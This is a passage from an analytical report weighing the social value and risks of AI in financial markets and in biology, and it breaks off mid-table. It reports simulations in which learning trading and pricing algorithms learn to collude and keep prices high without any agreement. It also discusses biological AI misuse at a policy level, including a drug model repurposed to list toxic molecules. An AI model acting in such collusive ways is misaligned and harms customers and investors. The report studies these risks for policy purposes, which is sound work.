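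These ratios exclude trading costs, which matter a great deal for a portfolio that changes every month. Suppose a strategy earns 1% a month before costs and replaces all its shares monthly. If it pays 0.3% to sell the old shares and 0.3% to buy the new ones, it earns 0.4% a month after costs.

*Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions* (Avramov, Cheng and Metzker, 2023) found that much of the profit from machine-learning models that forecast share returns came from shares that are hard to trade, such as those of very small or financially distressed companies. Profits fell considerably without these shares and fell further after reasonable trading costs. The forecasts still had some value, including for choosing which shares to buy.

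Both papers measure what an investor could earn, which is a private gain. If one fund buys a share before it rises, whoever sold it misses the rise. There may also be a social gain, because a month is long enough for a more accurate price to affect which companies can raise money cheaply. Showing a social gain would require evidence that companies invested differently, which can't be found in a portfolio's returns.

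### Deciding who gets a loan

A lender with a better model can gain by making loans that no bank would have made before, or by taking customers from other banks. Suppose it finds 100 reliable applicants whom every bank used to turn down. If each borrower is £600 better off with the loan and the lender makes £200 on it, the lender's profit is £20,000 and the social gain is £80,000. Suppose instead that it identifies 100 reliable customers of another bank and wins them over with the same loan at the same price. The lender again makes £20,000, but the other bank loses £20,000 and the borrowers are no better off, so there is no social gain.

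Better forecasts can also leave some borrowers worse off. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared machine learning with older statistical methods on American mortgage data. They found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In their model of the mortgage market, it also widened differences in interest rates between and within groups.

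These results come from a simulation of how lenders would use the forecasts, so they are weaker evidence than a record of what lenders did. But they show why a lower default rate at one bank is a poor measure of social value. The bank may have lowered its rate by turning away people who would have repaid, or by leaving riskier borrowers to its competitors.

### Catching fraud

Fraud detection has a more direct claim to social value, because when a bank stops a fraudulent payment in time, the owner keeps the money. The would-be thief forgoes the same amount, but few people would count that as a cost. Fraud also uses up real resources, such as the hours victims and investigators spend dealing with it.

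Even so, a bank's model adds far less than the total fraud it stops. Suppose criminals attempt £100 million of fraud against a bank in a year. Its old rules would have stopped £60 million and a new model stops £75 million, so the model adds £15 million. If the criminals then steal an extra £5 million from other banks, the net amount prevented falls to £10 million. Subtracting £2 million for the trouble that false alarms cause honest customers, and £1 million to run the system, leaves a social gain of £7 million. If the bank has to refund victims, its own gain is £14 million, because it saves £15 million in refunds and pays only the running costs.

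## What restrictions on trading and pricing algorithms have done

Regulators and exchanges have already restricted some trading programs, so researchers can study how the restrictions affected investors. The best-measured example, a Canadian fee on order messages, made trading more expensive. Exchanges have also tried delays and halts, economists have proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions, and American cities and states have acted against software that sets rents. Some of these measures target speed races, which cost an estimated $5 billion a year. Regulators also worry about sudden crashes, firms that all act alike, and programs that learn to keep prices high.

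### The flash crash

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The Dow Jones index of large companies fell by about 1,000 points, or roughly 9%, according to Pension Pulse's *The Wall Street Code?* (2013), a blog post otherwise sympathetic to high-frequency traders.

In a joint report that autumn, staff of the two American market regulators described how the fall reinforced itself. A large investor was selling index futures through an execution program that matched its pace to trading volume, regardless of price. When fast traders began passing the same futures back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster into a falling market. Many other firms had set their programs to pause after a sharp move, and few buyers remained.

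Fixed rules can produce this sequence, so a limit on machine learning or training compute would not have prevented it. The social cost is harder to determine than the mechanism. Once prices recovered, buyers had gained what sellers lost, so the lasting cost comes from investors who trade less afterwards, or from a fall that bankrupts a fund before prices can recover.

### Many firms acting on similar models

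Suppose ten funds each have a 5% chance of deciding to sell on a given day. The chance that all ten sell on the same day is about one in ten trillion if they decide independently, but one in 20 if they all follow the same model. Sharing a model doesn't make any single fund look riskier, so a supervisor who inspects them one at a time will miss the problem.

Different copies of a learning algorithm can also end up acting alike. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulated AI investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a mutual fund. The investors that used Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward, all withdrew, even when the fund's assets were sound. Investors built on language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but their decisions were hard to predict when the fund's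 condition was middling.

The team blames the hot stove effect. An algorithm that loses money once by staying invested may avoid doing so again, and so never learn that staying invested is usually profitable. Forcing firms to buy their models from different suppliers would not help much if all the models learned this way.

Real markets have shown little sign of this so far. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

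Hall's warning is about what could happen. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee still sees only limited use of AI agents in systemically important functions. In a survey of financial firms published that October, 46% of respondents had agents that could act within defined limits, but only 2% had given any agent broad autonomy. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk jobs such as research, but that this could change quickly.

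The Bank of England's latest published assessment, its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), gives at least as much weight to other dangers, especially cyber attacks, operational failures and the dependence of many firms on the same technologies and providers. In a Federal Reserve survey, 87% of contacts named AI as a salient risk. However, CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* lists their worries as cyber attacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in AI earnings, so the figure is weak evidence of concern about trading programs.

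Supervisors may also be slow to notice a change. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, named correlated markets as a possible danger of AI (Finadium, *FSB calls for review of existing regs as AI adoption accelerates*). In October 2025 it found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring such dangers (A&O Shearman, *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities*, 2025). Central banks are now building a simulated market to observe how language models manage portfolios (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

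### High prices without an agreement

Suppose two petrol stations each earn £1,000 a day at a high price and £600 at a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns £1,500 that day, a gain of £500. If its rival then matches the low price, both earn £600 a day, £400 less than if the first station had left its price alone. After two days of matched prices, the first station has lost £800, more than it gained by undercutting. The owners can work this out without speaking to each other, and a program can learn it from its own profits.

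Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) found that Q-learning programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other charged low prices in response for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports a similar result for trading. Its simulated speculators are learning algorithms with some private information about what a share is worth. Heavy buying pushes the price up and reveals this information, so the group earns most if everyone trades cautiously, although each speculator has an incentive to trade more. The algorithms kept their profits above the competitive level, and prices became less informative.

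The trading algorithms came to trade cautiously in two ways. In the first, a suspicious price move triggers a spell of heavy trading, which makes it costly for any algorithm to abandon caution. In the second, an algorithm tries trading heavily, loses money through bad luck and gives up on that strategy too soon. If every algorithm makes the same mistake, they all trade cautiously without any threat of retaliation.

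Neither result comes from a real market. Yang (2025), who discussed the trading paper at a workshop, says it studies what the algorithms do once their learning has stabilised. Real algorithms may not reach that point, because trading firms change their programs and the market changes too. The results show that collusion without an agreement is possible, which is a good reason to look for it, but they can't be used to estimate how much it costs investors.

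Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement, communication or intent. The word hardly matters for measuring harm, because customers pay the same high price either way, but it matters a great deal in competition cases, where courts usually look for an agreement. A rule aimed only at agreements would miss programs that each learned the behaviour independently.

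### Canada's fee on order messages

A trading program sends the exchange a message every time it posts, changes or cancels an order. Canada's market regulator, IIROC, used to recover the cost of watching the market by charging for trades. On 1 April 2012 it began charging for messages too. It wanted to share out its costs, not to curb fast trading, but firms that send many messages paid most of the fee.

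Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, used data that identified the source of each order on the Toronto exchange. They compared March with April 2012 for 248 companies, adjusting for market volatility. Out of 3,516 trading identities, they picked out 94 that sent unusually many messages. These 94 sent most of the market's messages and mainly behaved like market makers, because 74% of their trading came from offers they had posted for others to accept.

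After the fee began, the number of messages fell by about 30% and the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. Market makers widened the gap because they were updating their prices less often. But losses from out-of-date offers grew by more than the gap did, so traders who posted offers kept less of the gap.

The effects differed between small investors, who trade through retail brokers, and institutions that build up or sell large positions.

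| | Accepting other traders' offers | Posting offers | All trades together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small investors | No clear change in cost or return | More losses from out-of-date prices; lower returns | Lower returns |
| Institutions | Paid a wider gap, but returns almost doubled | More losses from out-of-date prices; no change in returns | No change in returns |

Returns here cover a single day, up to the closing price. Institutions did better despite paying a wider gap between buying and selling prices, because they more often accepted other traders' out-of-date prices. Small investors lost because nearly half of their trading came from posted offers, which they could not watch as closely as a machine could. The rule therefore hurt the people whom campaigners against fast trading usually want to protect, even though it appeared to burden fast traders.

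The fee itself was tiny, at about $0.00022 a message in April. An average identity in the message-heavy group sent 250,000 messages a day:

250,000 × $0.00022 = $55 a day

Malinova and colleagues think firms cut back so sharply because they could not predict what they would owe. Each firm's charge depended on other firms' messages as well as its own, and if a few heavy users left, the rest would pay more. A fixed price announced in advance might have had a much smaller effect.

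The study covers only a short period, so something else that changed in April 2012 could explain its results. It is reassuring that American message traffic showed no notable drop at the time, and that researchers who followed a smaller Canadian exchange for 19 months also found wider gaps. *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019) reports that high-frequency traders' daily messages fell by about 20%, so the evidence that these firms reacted does not depend on one team's way of classifying traders.

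France taxes cancelled orders more directly. According to the Tax Policy Center, the tax covers traders whose computers send, change or cancel orders within half a second. They pay 0.01% of the value of changed or cancelled orders beyond 80% of the value of all the orders they send that day. A trader who sends €100 million of orders in a day and cancels €95 million pays 0.01% of €15 million, or €1,500. Traders below the threshold pay nothing, but the tax can still fall on market makers who change or cancel orders to correct out-of-date prices. In theory, such a tax also does little to keep fast market makers trading when prices swing sharply.

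### Speed bumps and batch auctions

A speed bump is a short delay that an exchange adds to incoming orders. If it delays every message equally, the fastest trader still arrives first. To stop fast traders from sniping old prices, the exchange has to delay orders that accept an offer but let cancellations straight through. Traders usually win the race by microseconds, so a one-millisecond delay gives a slightly slower market maker ample time to withdraw an old price.

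The delay also gives the market maker time to withdraw a price that is up to date. Suppose a pension fund splits an order to buy 10,000 shares across several exchanges at once. A market maker sees the trade on one exchange and cancels its offer on the delayed one before the fund's order gets through. The fund then has to buy the remaining shares at a higher price.

In 2015, TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, began delaying orders that accept posted offers to buy or sell. Trading costs across the Canadian market did not detectably change. The exchange changed its fees at the same time, so nobody can isolate the effect of the delay, and traders who disliked the delay could go to other exchanges.

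Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a bigger change called frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a moment and match them all at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. If it held an auction every tenth of a second, a trader who was 10 microseconds faster would benefit only when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one time in 10,000.

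Auctions also help a market maker who fails to cancel in time. If a share on offer at £10.00 is suddenly worth £10.05, the first sniper in a continuous market buys it for £10.00. In an auction, snipers have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards £10.05, so the market maker loses little.

An article from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, calls auctions a more complete solution than speed bumps, though Budish co-wrote it. It also says some high-frequency firms favour speed bumps, presumably because they don't always win the races. Aquilina and colleagues' forecast of a 17% saving from ending the races is based on a continuous market, and switching to auctions could bring costs of its own. For instance, a firm that buys on one exchange and sells on another to limit its risk would find this harder if the exchanges held their auctions at different times.

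### Trading halts

A halt stops all trading for a set time after a large price move. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the index futures for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. A pause plausibly helps by interrupting programs that sell regardless of price and by giving buyers time to notice a bargain. But this was a single event, and prices might have recovered without the pause.

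China had a worse experience with a longer halt. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that closed the share market for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days, and the regulator suspended it. A five-second pause gives investors almost no reason to rush, but investors who expect to be locked in until the next morning have a strong reason to sell before the halt, which pushes prices towards the limit.

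Breeden has raised the idea of a similar safeguard for AI, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models caused a collapse. Such a rule would do very little harm on ordinary days. Its usefulness would depend on what triggers it and how long the pause lasts, and central banks can test both in simulations before relying on the rule.

### Software that sets rents

The American company RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that the software let landlords push up rents together. This concern is simpler than the one about programs that learn to collude on their own, because competing landlords were using the same company's product.

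The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) estimated that tenants in buildings using pricing software paid an average of $70 a month extra because of it, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. Those figures imply that about 4.5 million homes were affected. In Atlanta, where about 68% of multifamily landlords used the software, the estimate was $181 a month, according to Axios's *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Atlanta renters* (2024).

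The Council, which advised the president, estimated these increases with a model rather than observing them. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) describes two sets of modelled rents for each city. In one, all landlords with the same software choose the rents that earn them the most as a group. In the other, each landlord maximises its own profit. The estimated cost is the difference between the two, so it assumes full coordination. If landlords achieved only half of the modelled increase, tenants paid $1.9 billion extra. RealPage complained that the Council had never contacted it, according to Axios' *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024).

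Most of the extra rent moves from tenants to landlords, so it does not measure the social loss. Suppose landlords let 100 flats at $1,500 a month, and each occupied flat costs them $300 a month. They raise the rent by $70 and three flats stay empty. The other 97 tenants pay the landlords $6,790 more. The social loss comes from the three empty flats. The landlords lose $3,600 on them, and the three households that would have lived there lose perhaps $35 each, for a total of $3,705. Someone who wants to protect tenants can reasonably count the $6,790 as well, but should say that it is a transfer.

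In 2024, San Francisco banned programs that use competing landlords' private data to set rents, and in 2025 New York State passed a law against rent-setting programs that coordinate landlords. When Portland considered a ban, the International Center for Law & Economics (2025) urged the city to reject it and build more homes, arguing that pricing software makes competitive markets more efficient. The Council agrees that a housing shortage is the main cause of high rents, but that does not settle whether the software also raises them.

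Under the Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, announced in November 2025, the company could go on selling its software, but the software could no longer use competitors' current private data to recommend rents. RealPage could train its models on such data only once the data was 12 months old. A landlord with ten empty flats could still learn from the software that its rents were too high. To find out whether such rules lower rents, researchers would need to compare similar buildings in places with and without the rules, before and after the rules took effect.

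### Which step the rule makes harder

The Canadian fee went wrong because it charged for messages that market makers need to send to offer good prices. A sniper can profit from one well-timed message, while a market maker may have to update hundreds of offers when an index moves. Batch auctions would remove the reward for being slightly faster and leave market makers free to correct their prices. The RealPage settlement is similarly better targeted than a ban on all pricing software, since it restricts the use of shared data that could help landlords coordinate. Neither design yet has before-and-after evidence like that for the fee.

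A well-aimed rule also has to cover the other places where traders could take their business. One exchange with a speed bump can lose business to its rivals without changing the cost of trading in the country. Applying the rule to every exchange would stop traders from switching to a rival, but a mistake in the rule would then affect every investor, as the fee did. Regulators could limit that risk by first applying the rule to a random selection of shares and comparing them with the rest for a year. This would also provide the comparison group that the Canadian study lacked.

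## How much danger biological AI models add

Researchers have to estimate the danger of biological AI models from tests of what the models can design, trials of what people can do in a laboratory, and forecasts. They can't measure it directly, as regulators can when they try out a trading rule on a few hundred shares, because the harm people fear most is an epidemic that someone causes with a model's help, and no such epidemic is known.

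### Three kinds of model

Structure predictors such as AlphaFold 2 do not design new molecules, and a protein's shape alone does not show whether the protein would hurt anyone. Someone who already had a harmful design could use a predictor to check it.

Molecule-design models propose new proteins or drug-like chemicals to fit a goal the user sets. RFdiffusion, for instance, designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. A model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a poisoner design a toxin. A toxin can't copy itself, so it harms only the people exposed to it. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, therefore expect the damage from such designs to stay local.

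Genome-scale sequence models, such as Evo 2, are trained on the DNA of many organisms and generate long new sequences. A whole genome could in principle be that of a pathogen that spreads from person to person, so the possible harm is far greater than with a toxin, but designing one is also far harder.

Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, put protein structure and protein design in one category. They rate the category a moderate risk, and a higher one if the user can also get DNA made. Restrictions on the two are better judged separately, because a ban on structure predictors would not stop anyone from generating designs.

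### From a design to an epidemic

A design on a computer harms nobody. Before it could cause an epidemic, all of the following would have to happen:

1. Someone decides to attack and settles on a plan.
2. The attacker designs an agent, or chooses one that already exists.
3. The attacker obtains materials and equipment.
4. The attacker builds the agent.
5. Tests show that it works. If they don't, the attacker goes back to the design.
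6. The attacker produces enough of it and releases it.
7. It spreads faster than health authorities can contain it.

An attempt that fails at any stage causes no epidemic, so the chances multiply. Suppose an attacker with all the materials has a 20% chance of finding a workable design, a 10% chance of building it and a 10% chance of getting it through testing, and that a release then has a 25% chance of starting an epidemic:

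0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If a design model raises the first chance to 80%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 500, so the model adds 0.0015 to the risk of each attempt. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of building the design, the same model adds only 0.00015. The risk a model adds is proportional to the chance of success at each stage it does not make easier, so that risk can grow even if the model does not change. For example, if laboratory robots later raised the chance of building the design from 1% to 10%, the design model would add ten times as much risk.

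This arithmetic covers a single attempt. A model might also tempt more people to try, or make a successful attack worse.

A biological design model doesn't help an attacker who uses an existing agent, because there is nothing to design, though a general-purpose model might still help with planning and troubleshooting. The Belfer Center thinks this kind of practical help is the most immediate risk, because language models and open biological tools could lower the barriers for people who lack expertise.

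Chan and colleagues expect the help from biological AI models to depend on the attacker. Lone individuals would gain information but still get stuck on the laboratory work, while an organised group could pool the skills needed to use it. A state programme already has experts, so it would gain the least in relative terms, but a small improvement there could matter more.

### The toxic molecules of 2022

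The best-known demonstration of misuse covers only the design stage. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-discovery model to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it listed tens of thousands of candidates, including some known agents, as Chan and colleagues recount.

The exercise showed how quickly people who understand a useful model can turn it to harmful use, but not how many of the candidates would work. The National Academies point out that a usable molecule must be possible to make, must reach the right place in the body and must act on the right target there, and that it is difficult to meet many such requirements at once with a model. The known agents on the list gave attackers no new capability, and a new poison would be of little extra help to an attacker who could already make an old one.

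Models have since become much better at designing single molecules. Chan and colleagues report that one protein-design system produced molecules that bound their targets 3 to 300 times as strongly as those from earlier methods, and that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed working proteins of this kind on its own. But the Academies stress that a biological agent that spreads is much harder to design than a toxic molecule, so success in designing toxic molecules is weak evidence that models can design such an agent.

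### What the models can design

The Academies' committee graded three harmful tasks by how far the tools of early 2025 could help.

| Task | What the tools could do | What held them back |
|---|---|---|
| Design a toxin or other simple molecule | Design new ones and redesign known ones | Someone still has to make and test the result |
| Make an existing pathogen more harmful | Perhaps predict a few specific features | Thin data; many features interact |
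| Design a new virus | Nothing usable | No suitable data known to exist |

The committee's argument rests mainly on a shortage of data. AlphaFold learned from decades of measured protein structures. For viruses, the measurements that matter are of behaviour, such as how easily a virus spreads, and few exist. Public archives hold more than 15 million sequences of one well-studied virus, but researchers have measured the behaviour of only a small fraction of them. Even the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies, for which the data are unusually good, need repeated rounds of design and testing.

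The committee also concluded that biological AI models do not make physical production easier. It did not attempt a full risk assessment, which would have to cover attackers' intentions as well as the technology.

Part of the National Academies' assessment of viruses is now out of date. They advised the government to reassess the risk of biological weapons if a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. Researchers have since used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. This is close enough to the National Academies' condition to justify a reassessment.

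The AI-designed phages are still a long way from a human epidemic. The researchers based the designs on a small, well-known phage, and Chan and colleagues cite later work by Black and colleagues, which found that the viable genomes stay close to known ones. Other studies found that Evo 2's sequences poorly reproduce the large-scale organisation of real genomes. A dangerous human virus would also need a combination of traits that a phage in a dish does not, such as the ability to spread between people and withstand their immune systems. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study that had experimentally confirmed a new human pathogen designed by AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) described progress in biological tools that spring as "steady, incremental".

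### An index of 57 tools

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated individual tools in their 2025 index, whereas the National Academies assessed what the technology as a whole could do. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the team searched eight categories, from protein engineering to automated experiments, and found 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give 1,107). The team then scored 57 of the most advanced on their capabilities for misuse and on how mature and available they were.

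RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools it assessed "Red", the level of highest concern, and 15 "Amber", which calls for a closer look case by case. Several of the Red tools perform tasks such as predicting which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Vaccine developers want the same predictions, so people who prepare for epidemics are among those who would lose most if these tools were restricted.

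The 13 Red tools make up 23% of the 57, but that share does not apply to biological AI in general, because the team chose the 57 for being advanced. If none of the other tools deserved a Red rating, the share among all 1,131 would be about 1%.

Developers do not seem to have held back the more worrying tools. Chan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 highest-concern tools (61.5%) are fully open, and that the index team found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people can get it.

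A Red rating measures neither the probability of harm nor uplift. For example, two open tools that make the same predictions equally well could both be rated Red, even though an attacker who lost access to one would use the other.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence on the stages after design comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

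Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, working alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for doing the tasks.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) finished all three, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

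The trial had too few successes to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The success rate with chatbots was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% succeeded without chatbots, that interval allows a success rate with them of anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, a difference that would have been easy to detect. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do rule out a success rate with chatbots close to the planned 40%.

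The other results lean towards a small benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with chatbots and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People with chatbots also got further through the procedures, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that chatbots multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

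The participants' experience with the chatbots helps explain the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single chatbot, and participants who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells. In the DNA task, the chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not easily spot the mistake.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The team registered its main outcome beforehand, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from, so the funding is not a strong reason to doubt the results.

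The trial tested general-purpose chatbots from mid-2025, not biological AI models. Participants did not need a biological model because the team told them what to build. The trial is only indirectly relevant to design models, in that it gives a rough idea of how hard the building stage is for a novice. Across both groups, one in 17 participants finished the core tasks, even though they had a stocked laboratory and the tasks were simpler and more separate than in a real project. Novices like these would rarely manage to build even a perfect design. The trial did not cover trained biologists, who would get more out of a design model and are more likely to be able to build what it proposes.

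### Will laboratory skill remain a barrier?

Biologists often say that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to write down. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, starts from the view that a lack of skill often hinders untrained people more than a lack of knowledge.

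The best evidence for a barrier comes from comparing the Boston trial with a study of computer-based work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The Boston trial found no clear effect on finishing the work in a laboratory. The two studies used different people and tasks, but the contrast is what one would expect if models help most with the parts that don't involve physical work.

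The same trial also gives some reason to expect the barrier to fall. Hong and colleagues had thought growing human cells would be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without chatbots managed it. Videos seem to provide some of this tacit knowledge. Chan and colleagues also describe a later analysis, according to which experts overstate the barrier and current leading models can guide a user accurately through rebuilding a live virus. Accurate guidance is an advance on the chatbots of 2025, which gave wrong advice about materials, but a novice may still fail to follow it successfully.

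Automation could matter more, because a robot needs no manual skill from its user. Every AI agent tested beat the typical expert at laboratory-automation tasks in ABC-Bench, a set of tests that Chan and colleagues review. A liquid-handling robot then used scripts from one OpenAI model to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments. Another system, BioMARS, used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents' ability to run biological tools may also reduce the expertise a user needs for design.

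These demonstrations show what the robots can do for researchers who already have them, but not that an outsider could obtain one or persuade a company that owns one to do dangerous work. The disagreement is therefore largely about who will be able to use automated laboratories and whether anyone checks what they ask for. The National Academies otherwise stress how difficult production is, but they single out better automated laboratories as a development that could remove that difficulty.

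There is good evidence that the barrier held for novices in 2025. The evidence that it will last is much weaker, because the models and robots are changing and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed forecasters who expected only slow change. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with chatbots would finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. But most of them had overestimated the 2025 result by a wide margin, so their forecasts for later years may also be far from correct.

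### Published probabilities

Nobody appears to have published a probability that biological AI models in particular will cause a catastrophe. The available figures are for human-caused epidemics, whatever the means, or for attacks by individuals, and most of the research is about how language models might change those figures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. Parry and colleagues, from the same institute, questioned 77 people before they learned the results of the Boston trial, and 65 of them again afterwards. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases with expert judgement in a simple model.

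| Source | Event | Yearly probability | Condition that would raise it | Probability then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | A repeat of the trial finds 25% success with chatbots and 5% without | 0.7% |
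| GovAI | Epidemic that a lone attacker causes | 0.15% | AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a complex virus, and helps plan attacks | 1.0% |

The first two rows are median forecasts for 2028, and individual answers varied widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The event also includes accidents such as laboratory leaks, so the probability of a deliberate attack is lower.

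The condition in the first row had been met by April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists on the test. By their own forecasts, the experts should then have put the risk at 1.5%. But the panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed later gave a median of 0.3%, and the median among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results fell to 0.2%. The two panels differed, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason to be careful with the conditional figures. People may expect a test score to matter more before a model reaches it than they do afterwards.

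GovAI's condition is closer to something a trial could measure. The upper end of the Boston trial's interval, a rise of more than ten percentage points, just meets it. But the condition is about making a complex virus from start to finish, which is much harder than the trial's tasks, and the trial's central estimate was a small fall. The 2025 results therefore give little support to the 1.0% figure, though they can't rule it out.

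GovAI puts the increase from 0.15% to 1.0% at 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. Dividing the deaths by the added probability shows what kind of epidemic the model has in mind:

12,000 ÷ 0.0085 = about 1.4 million deaths

If a typical epidemic killed 140,000 people instead, expected deaths would fall to 1,200 a year with the same probabilities. An estimate of H, the expected harm a system adds in a year, depends as much on the assumed death toll as on the probability.

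The median of 0.2% covers accidents, attacks without AI and attacks with a chatbot's help, as well as any in which a biological AI model made the difference. A figure for biological models alone therefore depends on what share of the total they account for. If it were a tenth, the probability would be 0.02% a year, or 1 in 5,000. The tenth is only an illustration, and no published study supports it or any other share. Structure predictors would account for only part of that share, which also includes the risk from models that design molecules, write genomes or predict how pathogens behave.

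## How much danger a biological restriction removes, and what it costs researchers

A rule can reduce the danger from biological AI models by keeping hazardous data out of their training, controlling new data on pathogens, limiting who may use the finished model, or stopping people from buying the DNA they would need to build what the model designed. No published study seems to have measured how much misuse any of these rules would prevent, and the main proposals contain no estimate. But we can rank the rules roughly by working out which attackers each would miss and which researchers it would delay.

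### Leaving hazardous data out of training

A model trained without data on viruses should be bad at predicting or designing them. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. ESM3's developers left viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of their protein model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that ESM3 then did noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2 was poor at predicting which variants of human viruses would thrive.

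Most users lose little from the restriction. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American network of engineering biologists, reports that the general performance of ESM3 and the first Evo did not suffer significantly. A chemist who designs enzymes would hardly notice the difference. Virologists lose the most, because a model that lacks the ability to help an attacker with a virus is also unable to help a vaccine developer with it, even if her identity has been verified.

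The Frontier Model Forum warns that capabilities removed by excluding training data may be partly recoverable. Rivera regards exclusion as effective only where the developer also controls access to the finished model. Exclusion also has no effect on models whose developers kept the data in, and any of these that a virologist can switch to is also available to an attacker.

The evidence for exclusion consists of benchmark scores. Nobody knows how far a lower score on a virus benchmark reduces the chance that an attack succeeds.

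### Controlling new pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues propose acting earlier, by restricting access to data. They sort biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). A version of the scheme appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
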